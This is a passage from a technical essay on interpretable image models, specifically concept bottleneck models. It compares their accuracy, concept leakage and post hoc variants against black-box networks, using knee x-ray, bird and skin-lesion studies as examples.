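where x is the input, w is a list of weights scaled to length 1, and cos(w, x) is 1 if the two point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The constant B sets how heavily the unit penalizes a poor match. For a given input, the cosine term is just a number, so the output is a weighted sum with nothing left over. The same holds for a whole stack of these layers.

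*FaCT* (Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) added a concept layer to such networks with a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites a layer's values as a combination of a few active features. The concepts' contributions add up exactly to the score for each category, and the pixels' contributions add up exactly to each concept's activation. In one photograph of a school bus, a concept for the color yellow contributed 4.3% of the score for "school bus". In another case, the model mistook basketball for volleyball, and the breakdown showed that concepts such as balls, jerseys and limbs had contributed to both scores.

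These models lost less than 3% in accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, compared with the same networks without the concept layer. In a study, 38 volunteers rated the concepts as much more interpretable than the network's original units. Adding the pixel maps raised the ratings of concepts from early layers by about half a point on a five-point scale.

An exact breakdown doesn't necessarily predict what would happen if the image changed. For example, a single unit with weights 0.6 and 0.8 and B = 2 outputs 5 when its inputs are 3 and 4, because they match the weights perfectly. The second input contributes 3.2 of that output, but removing it lowers the output to 1.08, not 1.8, because the remaining input matches the weights less well and the cosine falls to 0.6. In the terms of Madsen and colleagues, the breakdown is only approximately causally faithful.

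The approximation does seem good. When Parchami-Araghi and colleagues deleted concepts in order of their contribution, the scores fell faster than when they ordered them by other measures of importance. At one layer, deleting a few concepts made accuracy collapse, because a small group of concepts contributed to every decision.

The greater difficulty for a radiologist is that nobody chose these concepts in advance. The researchers found them in the trained network and could then use CLIP to name them. In the sports example, CLIP suggested "balls" and "jerseys" for two concepts but "flexible" for another. An exact map of the pixels behind a concept helps people judge whether a name fits, but it does not ensure that any concept corresponds to a bone spur or explain why the network combines those pixels as it does.

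### Concepts built from smaller concepts

Rudin and colleagues objected that a bottleneck makes only one layer understandable, and wanted simple concepts to feed into complex ones. Hill, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026) take a step toward this in *Hierarchical Concept-Based Interpretable Models*. They start with a concept embedding model. If it has learned "contains vegetables", the vectors it uses for that concept may also distinguish onions from carrots, although nobody labeled either. They use a sparse autoencoder to look for such sub-concepts in the vectors, then train a new model that includes them.

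In the new model, the sub-concepts determine the probability of the broader concept:

p = ½ (p⁺ + 1 − p⁻).

Here p⁺ is the highest probability among sub-concepts, such as onions, that imply the broader concept, and p⁻ is the highest among those that occur only when it is absent. If p⁺ is 0.9 and p⁻ is 0.2, the probability that the picture contains vegetables is 0.85. A user can ask why the model reported vegetables and learn that it detected onions. If it was wrong about the onions, she can correct that too.

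The new model identified the species correctly in 74% of bird photographs, compared with 76% for the original concept embedding model. In a study of everyday photographs, 20 participants agreed that a sub-concept belonged under its broader concept 68% of the time, compared with 4% for random words. They agreed that a photograph showed the sub-concept 55% of the time, compared with 1% for random photographs. The sub-concepts are not arbitrary, but a user would often disagree with the model about what a picture shows.

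The researchers also kept only some of the sub-concepts they found, for most datasets those that matched concepts they already had labels for. A hospital without such labels would have to decide which sub-concepts meant anything. That might be worthwhile, because splitting "bone spur" could produce one group of x-rays with a hospital marker and another without, and so expose a shortcut nobody had suspected.

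A concept hierarchy doesn't always explain one concept in terms of another. *Hierarchical, Interpretable, Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Model* (Xie, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that uses general concepts to recognize a dog and specific ones to recognize its breed. Users get explanations at two levels of detail, but the model computes the two sets of concepts separately from the same image network, so neither set explains the other. Training also relies on Grad-CAM, a post hoc explanation method, to make the two levels focus on similar regions of the image.

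A hierarchy does make some errors visible without labels. *Hyperbolic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) measures how often a model that predicts a specific concept, such as "school", also predicts the broader one, "building". A model that predicts a school but no building must have made a mistake. A knee model that predicted a large spur on the shinbone but no bone spurs would fail the same check. Passing the check proves much less than failing it, since both scores could depend on the same marker.

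### What a better remainder is worth

The regress applies to all of these designs. A radiologist can learn that the model reported a spur because the x-ray resembles a prototype, but not why the encoder represents the two as similar. The hierarchical model adds one step by explaining the spur through a sub-concept, but it leaves the prediction of the sub-concept unexplained. Anyone who requires a high-stakes model to be understandable from input pixels to output should reject all of these designs.

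If explanations have to stop somewhere, it matters what kind of claim they stop at. Checking the claim "this knee has a bone spur" for one patient tells a radiologist little about the next patient's knee. An explanation can instead stop at a claim about a prototype that the model uses for every patient, such as "this picture shows a bone spur." A radiologist can review the prototypes once, before the hospital starts using the model, and remove a bad one for all patients. Barnett and colleagues pruned 15 mammography prototypes to 11, and the area under the curve for margin types fell by only 0.004.

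This also helps with rare problems, which a random sample of patients can easily miss. If a marker appears in only 1% of knees but one of the model's prototypes includes it, a reviewer will see the marker among perhaps a hundred pictures. She might then cover it in other x-rays to test whether the spur score changes. If the encoder relied on a texture she couldn't see, she wouldn't know what to test.

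The remaining network is also easier to test when it only compares pictures. A hospital could compress an x-ray, adjust its brightness or use images of the same knee from two machines, and check that the match with each prototype stays about the same. These tests require no diagnosis or even a concept label, because the knee has not changed and the matches should not change either. Radiologists could then rate a sample of matches between different knees, where the right answer is less obvious. Given ProtoPNet's results, a hospital should not assume that a newer model would pass these tests.

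## What a bottleneck costs in accuracy

Even if a hospital could test every concept score, it would still want to know whether a bottleneck model grades knees as accurately as an ordinary network. That comparison tests Rudin's premise that an interpretable model need not be less accurate, and does so on images, where the premise is weakest.

The first results were encouraging. In 2020, Koh and colleagues compared their bottleneck models with a standard network and with a multitask network that learned to predict the concepts but didn't have to use them to predict the outcome.

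| Model | Knees: root mean square error in the grade | Birds: share of species wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Independent bottleneck | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential bottleneck | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint bottleneck | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Standard network | 0.441 | 17.5% |
| Multitask network | 0.425 | 16.2% |

On the knee task, all three bottleneck models did at least as well as the standard network. On the bird species task, the joint model's error rate was 2.4 percentage points higher than the standard network's, and the other two models' error rates were more than 6 points higher.

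The comparison with the standard network somewhat favors the bottlenecks, because that network was not trained on the concept labels. The multitask network was, and on knees its result was within 0.007 of the best bottleneck's, a gap smaller than the multitask network's own variation between training runs. The bottlenecks' advantage on knees may therefore come from the extra labels rather than the bottleneck. On birds, the joint model is 3.7 points less accurate than the multitask network, compared with 2.4 points less accurate than the standard network.

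### Why knees are a favorable case

Radiologists grade knees by the same signs that the ten concepts record, so the list leaves out very little that matters for the grade.

In such a case, a bottleneck can even help. Koh and colleagues found that a sequential knee model trained on about a quarter of the data performed about as well as the standard network trained on all of it. They also analyzed a simple linear version of the problem, in which the input has d features, the k concepts are noisy functions of the input, and the outcome is a noisy function of the concepts. With a lot of training data, the independent bottleneck's excess error (its error beyond the best possible) divided by the standard model's is at most

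(k/d × σ_Y² + σ_C²) / (σ_Y² + σ_C²),

where σ_Y² is the noise in the outcome and σ_C² the noise in the concepts. With 10 concepts, 1,000 features, and four times as much noise in the outcome as in the concepts, the ratio is at most 0.21. The bottleneck does well here because there are few concepts and they are less noisy than the outcome. But the analysis assumes that the outcome depends on the input only through the listed concepts.

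The ejection fraction is another outcome that people define in terms of concepts, and the bottleneck reduced accuracy only slightly there too. Once Han and Kim had trained their heart model on the true volumes, its average error was about 0.2 percentage points higher than that of a model without a bottleneck.

Even with the right concepts, a bottleneck can reduce accuracy if the network predicts them badly. Irfan and colleagues graded knees in two ways on 8,260 x-rays, also from the Osteoarthritis Initiative. A classifier that used only their 50 measurements of joint space, spurs and sclerosis got 54.0% of grades right, with a quadratic kappa of 0.63. The version that also used image features got 66.4% right, with a kappa of 0.84. They had specialists' labels for these findings on only 400 to 500 images, and their spur grades agreed poorly with the specialists' (an average kappa of 0.38,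 and 0.10 at the worst site). They attribute the gap to their limited summary of the x-ray, not to an unavoidable loss of accuracy from interpretability. That seems plausible, but a hospital without tens of thousands of labeled knees would face the same problem.

### Concepts missing from the list

In less favorable cases, the outcome may depend on features that no listed concept covers. A list of concepts C is complete if I(Y; X | C) = 0, meaning that the image X adds no information about the outcome Y beyond what the true concepts provide. Knab and colleagues point out that bottleneck models assume completeness, and that people rarely know all the relevant concepts in advance. If the list is incomplete, the model either loses the information that the concepts don't cover or leaks it through the concept scores.

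How much accuracy a missing concept costs depends on how it relates to the known ones. Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept frustration*, derived a formula for a simple model in which all the concepts follow a normal distribution and the outcome has two equally common values. The best accuracy that a predictor can reach from the known concepts is

accuracy = ½ + (1/π) × arctan(√(S/U)),

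where S is the variation in the outcome that the known concepts can predict and U is the variation that they can't.

For example, suppose a knee counts as severe if the sum of its spur size and cyst size is above average, and the model has a concept only for spurs. Spur size has a variance of 1. Cyst size is r times spur size plus an independent part, also with a variance of 1. Then U is 1, and

S = 1 + 2r + r².

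The 1 is the spurs' direct contribution, the r² is what can be inferred about cysts from spurs, and the 2r reflects whether the two push the outcome in the same direction. A model given both sizes would always be right. With spurs alone, the best accuracy is 75% if cysts are unrelated to spurs (r = 0). It rises to 81% if large cysts tend to accompany large spurs (r = 0.5), because the spur score partly substitutes for the missing concept, and falls to 65% if large cysts tend to occur with small spurs (r = −0.5).

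Parisini and colleagues call a missing concept *frustrating* if its links to the known concepts contradict the link between the known concepts themselves. Someone who travels toward the North Pole normally gets farther from the South Pole, but someone who dives into the ocean gets closer to both, which can't be explained without the concept of depth. In 600 simulated datasets, frustration lowered the accuracy of bottleneck models. Black-box models were about as accurate with a frustrating concept as with one that reinforced the known concepts, so the task itself had not become harder.

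A bottleneck can perform worse than a black box even when it isn't missing a concept. Parisini and colleagues noted in their earlier paper on leakage that an overly simple label predictor also lowers task accuracy.

### How much the bird attributes can explain

The bird attributes are far from complete. Saralajew and colleagues trained classifiers to identify species using only the crowdworkers' labels for each photograph. The best classifier got 37.5% right, while the reported accuracy for widely used bottleneck models is above 70%. A model that relied only on the named attributes could exceed 37.5%, because the labels contain mistakes and a yes-or-no label can't record shades of difference that a network might detect. Still, much of the reported accuracy probably comes from something other than those attributes.

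To find out where it comes from, they trained networks only on species-wide concept labels and then measured how often a linear classifier could identify the species from the concept scores. With a standard network that could use the whole image, the classifier was right 72% of the time. When each score could depend only on a 33-by-33-pixel patch, its accuracy fell to 43%, close to what the crowdworkers' labels support. Training the patch network on concepts and species together raised species accuracy to 55%, but concept accuracy fell from 90% to 71%.

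Concept embedding models identified 76.9% of species. A linear classifier that received only their concept scores, without the vectors, identified 69.7%. With labels for individual images, the accuracies were 67.5% and 52.2%, a gap about twice as large.

How much accuracy a bottleneck loses on birds depends on what information its scores are allowed to carry. Koh and colleagues' joint model was 2.4 points less accurate than a standard network. A model whose scores carry roughly what the attributes express would be about 40 points less accurate, although part of that difference comes from the small image patches, which can't show the shape of a whole bird.

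### Accuracy with a limited number of concepts

Because leakage can hide how much accuracy a bottleneck loses, researchers have begun to compare models that use the same number of concepts per prediction. *VLG-CBM* (2024) introduced the *number of effective concepts* (NEC), the average number of nonzero weights per class in a linear label predictor. Without a limit on the NEC, even a concept layer with random weights gave nearly the best possible accuracy, but its accuracy dropped quickly as the NEC fell.

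Developers lower the NEC by penalizing weights more heavily during training. To compare models at exactly 5, 10 or 20 concepts, *Hyperbolic Concept Bottleneck Models* trains label predictors with many different penalties and interpolates between the results.

The NEC restricts the whole vocabulary when there are few classes. With seven types of skin lesion, an NEC of 5 allows at most 35 concepts in total, even if lesions of the same type look very different. De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, therefore count the concepts that matter in each prediction. They multiply each concept's score by its weight, ignore the sign, and count how many of the largest contributions it takes to reach 95% of the total. If the contributions are 4, 3, 2, 0.6 and 0.4, the first three make up 90% of the total and the fourth brings the share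 to 96%, so the count is four. The average over all images and classes is the *number of contributing concepts* (NCC).

Their own model takes its concepts from a trained black box, and a vision-language model names and labels them. The table compares the accuracy of their model with that of the black box. The last column averages the results over six limits on the number of concepts, between 5 and 30.

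| Images | Black box | Bottleneck, NCC of 5 | Bottleneck, average over limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions, 7 types | 79.4% | 72.8% | 75.5% |
| Birds, 200 species | 76.7% | 73.7% | 74.2% |
| ImageNet, 1,000 categories | 76.2% | 72.2% | 73.6% |

The medical task has the largest gap, 6.6 points with five concepts. Some types of lesion are much rarer than others, but the gap is still 5.2 points when every type counts equally. Two earlier methods, which used concepts proposed by a language model, reached only 61% and 65% on skin lesions under the same limit. Some of their concepts, such as "warm to the touch", can't be seen in a photograph.

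The last column probably understates how much accuracy is lost with a bottleneck. De Santis and colleagues replaced the bird concepts with random words, and a model that could use ten or more words was about as accurate as one using the same number of real concepts. Real concepts were clearly better only when the model was limited to three to five, and even then random words did much better than chance. So limiting the number of concepts reduces leakage but doesn't eliminate it.

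The limit can also fail completely if the concept labels depend on the outcome. The original version of *VLG-CBM* labeled each concept as present only in images of the classes it had been assigned to. Even with random words as concepts, it matched the black box's accuracy on birds using one or two concepts per prediction, because learning such a concept is almost the same as learning the species.

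### Better image encoders

Many recent bottlenecks use a frozen image encoder, a network already trained to turn images into lists of numbers. If one linear layer computes the concept scores and a second computes the outcome, the two are equivalent to a single linear layer. With enough concepts, the model can match any linear classifier on the encoder's output, regardless of what the concepts are. In *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) built such models with random strings of letters as concepts. The models still classified more than 85% of images from 100 ImageNet categories correctly.

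Adding a nonlinear step before the concept scores made the choice of concepts matter. Replacing relevant concepts with random strings lowered accuracy by about 25 points, to roughly 60%. With relevant concepts, the model reached 85.5%, compared with 91.3% for a linear classifier on the same encoder. On Places365, which has photographs of 365 kinds of scene, the bottleneck model reached 35.4% and the linear classifier 47.3%. The researchers had trained both bottleneck models to imitate the linear classifier's outputs. Without this training, the models reached 82.3% and 33.6%.

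The gap shrinks with a better encoder and better concept labels. Tapli and colleagues tested four encoders with four models that supply concept labels by matching images to text. The table gives results for two of the encoders on the 100 ImageNet categories.

| Encoder | Linear classifier | Best bottleneck | Worst bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 91.3% | 90.1% | 85.6% |
| Perception Encoder | 96.6% | 96.1% | 93.6% |

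So a bottleneck on the newer encoder was more accurate than an unrestricted classifier on the older one. But Tapli and colleagues warn that their models still need to be tested for leakage, so some of the improvement may not come from the concepts.

The newest medical results vary in how much they show. *AnyBottle* (2026) reports that bottlenecks with few concepts match or exceed a black box on six datasets, but the black box was weak on skin lesions, so matching it there shows little. In *Beyond Explanation* (2026), a concept layer preserved a black box's accuracy on ultrasound images similar to the training data. On a harder test set that differed from the training data, the bottleneck at first performed much like the black box, and refining its concepts improved its accuracy.

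### What a rule about equal accuracy would require

Rudin's stronger policy proposal would forbid black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. If a bottleneck counts as interpretable, this rule would forbid the standard knee network of Koh and colleagues. It would allow the skin-lesion network of De Santis and colleagues, at least if regulators limited explanations to about five concepts.

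A claim that two models perform "equally well" would need a margin of error and a choice of test data. The skin-lesion test had about 1,500 images, so chance alone could shift an accuracy near 79% by about 2 points in either direction. In Koh and colleagues' test with shuffled backgrounds, the standard network got the species wrong 62.7% of the time and the bottlenecks 48% to 50%, although the standard network was more accurate on ordinary photographs. They attribute the bottlenecks' advantage to several species sharing each concept, so that each concept appears against many backgrounds during training. They don't expect every set of concepts to provide this protection.

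Because of leakage, a rule based only on accuracy could force a hospital to replace a black box with a bottleneck built on random words, which its doctors would understand no better. Regulators could require developers to limit the number of concepts and report how much accuracy falls when random words replace them. But stricter tests of this kind also widen the accuracy gap between bottlenecks and black boxes, so the rule would forbid fewer black boxes. Rudin's weaker proposal avoids this problem because it only requires developers to report how accurate interpretable models are. A hospital could see that a bottleneck with five readable concepts scores 6.6 points lower on skin lesions and decide whether the concepts were worth the loss.

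A bottleneck model that is slightly less accurate than a standard network on its own could outperform it if doctors correct the model's concepts. With two simulated corrections, the error of the knee models fell to about 0.3, well below the standard network's 0.441. Regulators would need to see this with real doctors, though, and the dermatologists who changed concepts in Furby and colleagues' study were no more accurate than those who didn't.

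Corrections also can't supply a concept that the model lacks. In Espinosa Zarlenga's experiment with 22 bird concepts, the independent bottleneck identified fewer species with all 22 corrected than the leaky hybrid model did after several corrections. If the feature that distinguishes a melanoma from a harmless mole isn't among the model's concepts, a dermatologist who sees it could correct every score and the model still couldn't use it.

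## Bottlenecks added to a finished network

A hospital may have an accurate network for grading knees but too few concept labels to train another. It could keep the network's image-processing layers and add a bottleneck after them, making a *post hoc CBM*. Despite its name, this model computes its output from concept scores alone, as an ordinary bottleneck model does. Whether it counts as interpretable by construction depends mostly on whether the hospital then uses it or the original network to make decisions.

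### The recipe

Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, build the model in four steps:

1. Freeze the network and remove its final layer, so that each image becomes a list of numbers, its features *a*.
2. For each concept, collect images with and without it, and fit the flat boundary that best separates their features. The direction at right angles to this boundary, *v*, represents the concept.
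3. Score each image by how far its features extend in that direction: score = (a · v) / (v · v). If an x-ray's features are (3, 1) and the direction for "bone spur" is (1, 2), the spur score is (3 + 2) / 5 = 1.
4. Train a linear label predictor on the scores and the true outcomes, with a penalty that pushes most of its weights to zero.

The second step produces a linear probe, like the ones Koh and colleagues fitted to their standard networks. Those probes had no effect on the network's output. In a post hoc CBM, however, the new final layer receives only the probes' scores, so a radiologist can correct those scores as in an ordinary bottleneck model.

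The concept images don't have to come from the network's training data. For a skin-lesion network, Yuksekgonul and colleagues took eight concepts, such as "blue-whitish veil", from a different dermatology dataset and used 50 pairs of images per concept. Without labeled images, developers can use CLIP to turn a concept's name into a direction, provided the frozen network is CLIP's image encoder. The researchers warn that CLIP is less reliable for specialized concepts like blue-whitish veils.

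They also built a hybrid, which adds the output of a second linear predictor that receives all the original features. The table gives the area under the ROC curve for skin lesions and accuracy for the other tasks.

| Task | Original network | Post hoc CBM | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions | 0.963 | 0.947 | 0.962 |
| Skin lesions, new dataset | 0.821 | 0.736 | 0.801 |
| Birds | 61.2% | 58.8% | 61.0% |
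| Photographs, 100 categories | 70.1% | 52.0% | 68.0% |

Yuksekgonul and colleagues write that eight concepts were enough to match the original network on both skin datasets. This claim is fair for the first dataset, but on the second the bottleneck scored 0.085 lower than the original network.

The hybrid recovers most of the lost accuracy through a part that nobody can read, which makes the model harder to repair. In one experiment, the training photographs of an object always included something else, such as a dog beside every table. The researchers set the weight of "dog" for "table" to zero and scaled up the remaining weights. Over ten such cases, accuracy rose from 65.6% to 75.0% for the plain bottleneck but only from 65.7% to 71.3% for the hybrid, probably because the hybrid's second predictor still had information about the removed concepts.

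### Replacing a model or imitating it

Suppose the hospital switches to the bottleneck model and stops using the original final layer. The model then calculates each grade from the concept scores and their weights. The label predictor, f, is as interpretable as in an ordinary bottleneck model, and the concept predictor, g, is just as opaque.

If the hospital keeps the original network because it is slightly more accurate, and displays the bottleneck's concepts next to the network's grades, the same bottleneck becomes a post hoc explanation, a simpler model that imitates a black box. Rudin's objection about fidelity then applies in full, since the bottleneck might grade a case "severe" because of a spur when the network relied on the joint space.

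Editing a bottleneck is a quick way to tell whether it makes the model's decisions or only imitates another network that does. In *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) changed ten weights in a model that classifies ImageNet photographs. The edits corrected 38 predictions on the validation images and made 17 correct ones wrong. If the bottleneck had only imitated another network, the edits would have changed the explanations but not the decisions.

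The two uses also need different tests. A bottleneck that replaces the original network has to be accurate, while one that imitates it has to give the same answer on each image, including where the original is wrong. Accuracy is a poor guide to agreement. The skin-lesion bottleneck of De Santis and colleagues was right 72.8% of the time with five concepts per prediction, and its black box was right 79.4% of the time. The two must disagree on at least 6.6% of images, and would disagree on 47.8% if they were never wrong on the same image. Even perfect agreement would not show that they reach their answers in the same way.

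Oikarinen and colleagues write that their explanations "are not approximated", unlike those from methods that approximate a network. This is true if their model replaces the original network. To build it, they had the language model GPT-3 propose concepts for each category and removed any that were too similar to the category's name, to avoid explanations like "this is a cat because it is a cat". CLIP then scored how well each concept fitted each training image, and a linear layer learned to produce a similar pattern of scores from the frozen network's features. Finally, they trained a sparse label predictor with 25 to 35 weights per category.

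The resulting model classified 72.0% of ImageNet photographs correctly, compared with 76.1% for the original network, and 74.3% of birds, compared with 76.7%. Some of the loss comes from using so few weights, since the original ImageNet network got 74.4% with an equally sparse final layer. A loss of four points may be acceptable if the model replaces the original network, but as an explanation of that network, it would give a different prediction for at least 4% of ImageNet photographs.

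### Concepts taken from the network itself

A list of concepts from an expert or a language model may include things the network never learned to detect. Newer methods therefore start from the network's own features and look for concepts there, often with a *sparse autoencoder*. This is a small network that rewrites the features *a* as a longer list *h*, in which most values are zero, and then tries to rebuild the features from that list:

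h = ReLU(W(a − b) + c)

â = Vh + b

ReLU sets negative values to zero, and training chooses the weights W and V and the constants b and c to minimize

‖a − â‖² + λ × (sum of the values in h).

The first term penalizes poor reconstruction and the second penalizes activity, so each image activates only a few units. Researchers hope each unit will then respond to one recognizable thing. They make *h* longer than *a* because networks seem to represent more patterns than they have units.

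The units have no names, so De Santis and colleagues showed GPT-4.1, a model that accepts images and text, ten images that activated a unit strongly and ten that didn't, and asked it to name the concept. Because they treat the name as a hypothesis about the unit, they then had GPT-4.1 label about 1,000 images per concept as showing the concept or not, and trained a new concept layer on those labels. Naming and labeling cost about 16 cents per concept.

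On test images, the concept scores predicted GPT-4.1's labels with an average area under the ROC curve of 0.90 for birds and 0.81 for skin lesions. High scores mean that the network can learn what GPT-4.1 labels "blue-gray ovoid nests", for example, but a dermatologist might disagree with those labels.

De Santis and colleagues ask whether their models can serve as "interpretable approximations" of black boxes, but their method is better suited to replacing a black box than to imitating one. The label predictor learns from the true outcomes, not from the black box's outputs, and the new concept layer may respond to something other than the units it came from. *Concepts from Representations* (2026) takes a related approach. It extracts concepts from a network's features, has multimodal language models summarize and score them, rebuilds each image's features from a few concepts, and trains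 a linear predictor on the result, again to perform the task rather than to imitate the network.

*AnyBottle* combines the two aims. It starts with a black-box "teacher" and a large pool of autoencoder units. In each round, it finds the images where the current bottleneck differs most from the teacher. It then looks for units active in regions the teacher used and the bottleneck didn't, and adds the unit that best accounts for the remaining difference. The final label predictor, however, learns from the true labels. The table compares its accuracy with the teacher's, with every category counting equally.

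| Images | Concepts selected | Difference from the teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects, 10 categories | 34 | +0.3 points |
| Dogs, 10 breeds | 37 | −1.8 points |
| Flowers, 102 species | 166 | +1.1 points |
| Skin lesions, 7 types | 447 | −2.2 points |

In a test on sentences from medical abstracts, the bottleneck was 15.9 points more accurate than a weak teacher. That is a good result if the bottleneck is meant to replace the teacher. But it also means the two disagreed on at least 15.9% of sentences, again weighting categories equally, so the bottleneck is unsuitable for explaining what that teacher does.

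*AnyBottle* acknowledges that its method selects concepts because they reduce disagreement with the teacher, whether or not they are correct. If a teacher for knee x-rays relied on a hospital marker, the method would tend to select a unit that responds to the marker. This could be an advantage over a list of standard signs of arthritis, which would not include the marker. A radiologist who read "letter in the corner" in a list of a few dozen concepts would know that something was wrong.

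But she could catch the problem only if the unit had the right name. *AnyBottle* names its units at the end and, unlike De Santis and colleagues, does not retrain them to fit their names. Each name is therefore a post hoc explanation of its unit, although the model's final step needs no such explanation. The paper recommends checking the names before relying on them for important decisions.

### Labels from a second black box

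These methods save human labor by adding other opaque models. In a label-free CBM, GPT-3 chooses the concepts, CLIP scores the training images, and the frozen network supplies the features. Of these three, only the frozen network runs when a new patient arrives, so GPT-3 and CLIP influence the model as a human annotator would. An opaque source of labels is acceptable if the labels are right. Nobody can follow how the crowdworkers who labeled the bird photographs recognized a curved beak, either.

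Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025), in *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, checked this on three datasets that already had reference labels. Each table cell gives precision, then recall. Precision falls when a labeler reports concepts that are absent, and recall falls when it misses concepts that are present.

| Labeler | Computer-drawn shapes | Celebrity faces | Birds |
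|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 32% / 30% | 58% / 65% | 53% / 58% |
| Grounding DINO | 18% / 64% | 56% / 54% | 97% / 90% |
| LLaVA | 13% / 13% | 69% / 67% | 92% / 66% |

Grounding DINO, which finds described objects in images, was excellent on birds and poor on everything else. All three labelers did worst on the simplest pictures, which were drawings of colored shapes. Debole and colleagues suspect that these drawings are too unlike the photographs the models learned from, since the models must have encountered plenty of colors and shapes. Medical images could cause the same problem. Oikarinen and colleagues themselves recommend using human concept labels where they exist, as in many medical datasets.

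A model could predict well even when its concepts were poor. When predicting recorded gender from the faces, a label-free CBM had an F1 score of 0.99, compared with 0.95 for a bottleneck trained on human labels, but its concept score was 0.41, compared with 0.75. On birds, the label-free model identified species about as well as the other (0.68 and 0.69), but its concept score was 0.25, compared with 0.91. Debole and colleagues call the concept score an area under the ROC curve. Guessing should then give 0.5, and two of the scores are lower than that, so it is safer to use them to rank the models than to read them as absolute levels.

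### Meaningless concepts and misleading labels

Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, explain how a model can predict well from bad concepts. Suppose a network has two features, a₁ and a₂, and its original final layer computes 3a₁ + a₂. Someone adds a bottleneck with two arbitrary scores, s₁ = a₁ + a₂ and s₂ = a₁ − a₂, and names them "wing" and "beak". The new label predictor can use

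2s₁ + s₂ = 2(a₁ + a₂) + (a₁ − a₂) = 3a₁ + a₂,

which equals the original output for every image. The weights are real and the arithmetic is correct, yet the explanation has nothing to do with wings or beaks.

A real network may have hundreds of features, but they usually vary together. If they vary in only *m* independent ways and the relationships are linear, *m* random directions are almost certainly enough to recover all of them. Schmalwasser and colleagues tested random directions on photographs in 100 categories, using CLIP's image encoder as the frozen network. As they added directions, accuracy rose toward that of a model without a bottleneck. Published designs with real concepts, including label-free CBMs, were only marginally better than the same number of random directions.

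They therefore measured the concepts directly, on artificial images of objects with a known shape, color and texture. The task was to sort the objects into 36 classes. For every bottleneck, they compared a label predictor trained on that bottleneck's scores with one that applies the correct rule for deriving classes from the true concepts. The second can succeed only if the scores measure the concepts they are named after.

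| Source of the concept labels | Concept accuracy | Task accuracy, trained predictor | Task accuracy, correct rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels, images from the task | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| True labels, abstract patterns | 77% | 100% | 21% |
| True labels with 25% random noise | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| CLIP | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| DINOv3 | 58% | 100% | 78% |
| Grounding DINO | 85% | 100% | 4% |

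All six models look nearly perfect if one checks only the trained predictor. The second row shows the risk of taking concept images from another source. The model learned "striped" and the other concepts from abstract patterns, where it recognized them 98% of the time, but much of what it learned did not carry over to the objects. The 85% concept accuracy in the last row looks respectable, probably because most concepts are absent from any one image, so a model can often be right by not reporting them.

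The third row is more encouraging. A quarter of the labels were wrong, but the errors were random, so they mostly canceled out in training. The errors of CLIP and the other labelers follow patterns. If a labeler marks a boat as present whenever there is water, the bottleneck will learn to detect water under the label "boat". In knee X-rays, occasional random misses of a bone spur would do little harm, but a labeler that marks a spur in every knee with a narrow joint space would merge the two concepts.

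Schmalwasser and colleagues propose separate measures for the two problems. To test borrowed images, a developer trains a simple classifier to tell them apart from the task's own images, using the frozen network's features. If the classifier's error rate is ε, the estimated difference between the two sets is

2(1 − 2ε).

The estimate is 0 if the classifier can only guess and 2 if it never makes a mistake. Across pairs of image sets, it had a correlation above 0.9 with how badly concepts learned on one set performed on the other. A hospital could run this test before borrowing bone spur images from another hospital, and it would not need concept labels for its own x-rays. The test assumes that both hospitals mean the same thing by "bone spur".

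For machine-made labels, the researchers propose measuring the size of the labeling errors and their correlation with the network's features, which is near zero for random errors. The average correlation was 0.142 for Grounding DINO, 0.152 for CLIP and 0.155 for DINOv3, so the researchers prefer Grounding DINO. Yet the model trained on its labels did worst with the correct rule. The models also differed in how they were trained, so the labels may not be the only cause, but such small differences in correlation are a weak basis for choosing a labeler. Computing the two measures also requires some true labels, which developers who use these labelers usually lack.

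### Corrections on chest x-rays

Faulty concepts matter most when a doctor tries to correct them. Marcinkevičs, Laguna and colleagues (2024) tested such corrections in *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models*, using two large collections of chest x-rays, with individual findings as the concepts and "any finding" as the outcome. On CheXpert, the post hoc CBM predicted the outcome better than an ordinary bottleneck model (an area under the ROC curve of 0.819 versus 0.786) but the concepts much worse (0.597 versus 0.723). On both collections, replacing the post hoc CBM's concept scores with the dataset's labels did not improve its predictions and sometimes made them worse. The researchers suggest that leakage may be responsible.

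Their own method leaves the original network in charge. It trains a probe *q* to read concepts from the network's internal values *z*. When a doctor enters the concept values c′, the method searches for new internal values z′ that minimize

λ × (error of q(z′) compared with c′) + distance between z and z′,

and the rest of the network computes its output from z′. This partly answers Koh and colleagues' point that nobody knows how to change one concept inside a standard network. The search finds a small change that satisfies the probe, although the change may affect other things that the probe doesn't measure.

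On the chest x-rays, such corrections did not help the original network. After the researchers retrained its later layers to respond to corrections, they improved its predictions, and the results were better than the ordinary bottleneck model's. So a model can respond well to a doctor's corrections even if the doctor can't see how it combines the concepts.

### Built in, explained afterward, or both

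Post hoc CBMs make the timing of the constraint, before or after training, look less important than the contrast between interpretable models and explained black boxes suggests. Ordinary bottleneck models often start with a network already trained for another purpose, as Debole and colleagues point out, and then adjust it to predict concepts. A post hoc CBM skips the adjustment. In both cases, the designer constrains the label predictor before training it, so that part is interpretable by construction if the bottleneck model is the one in use.

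Even when the final step needs no explanation, its inputs are readable only through concept names that may be wrong. When the images at hand have good concept labels, training ties each score to its name, at least as far as the labels can distinguish the concept from whatever accompanies it. With borrowed images, labels from CLIP, or names that a language model gives to finished units, the link between score and name is a claim about a network that already exists, and it can be wrong in the same way as any other post hoc explanation.

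A hospital that buys such a model would need to ask the vendor whether the bottleneck itself produces the grade and who labeled the spurs. If the original network still produces the grade, the vendor can switch it off and accept the loss in accuracy. If CLIP labeled the spurs, radiologists will have to label some of the hospital's own x-rays before anyone knows what the spur score measures.
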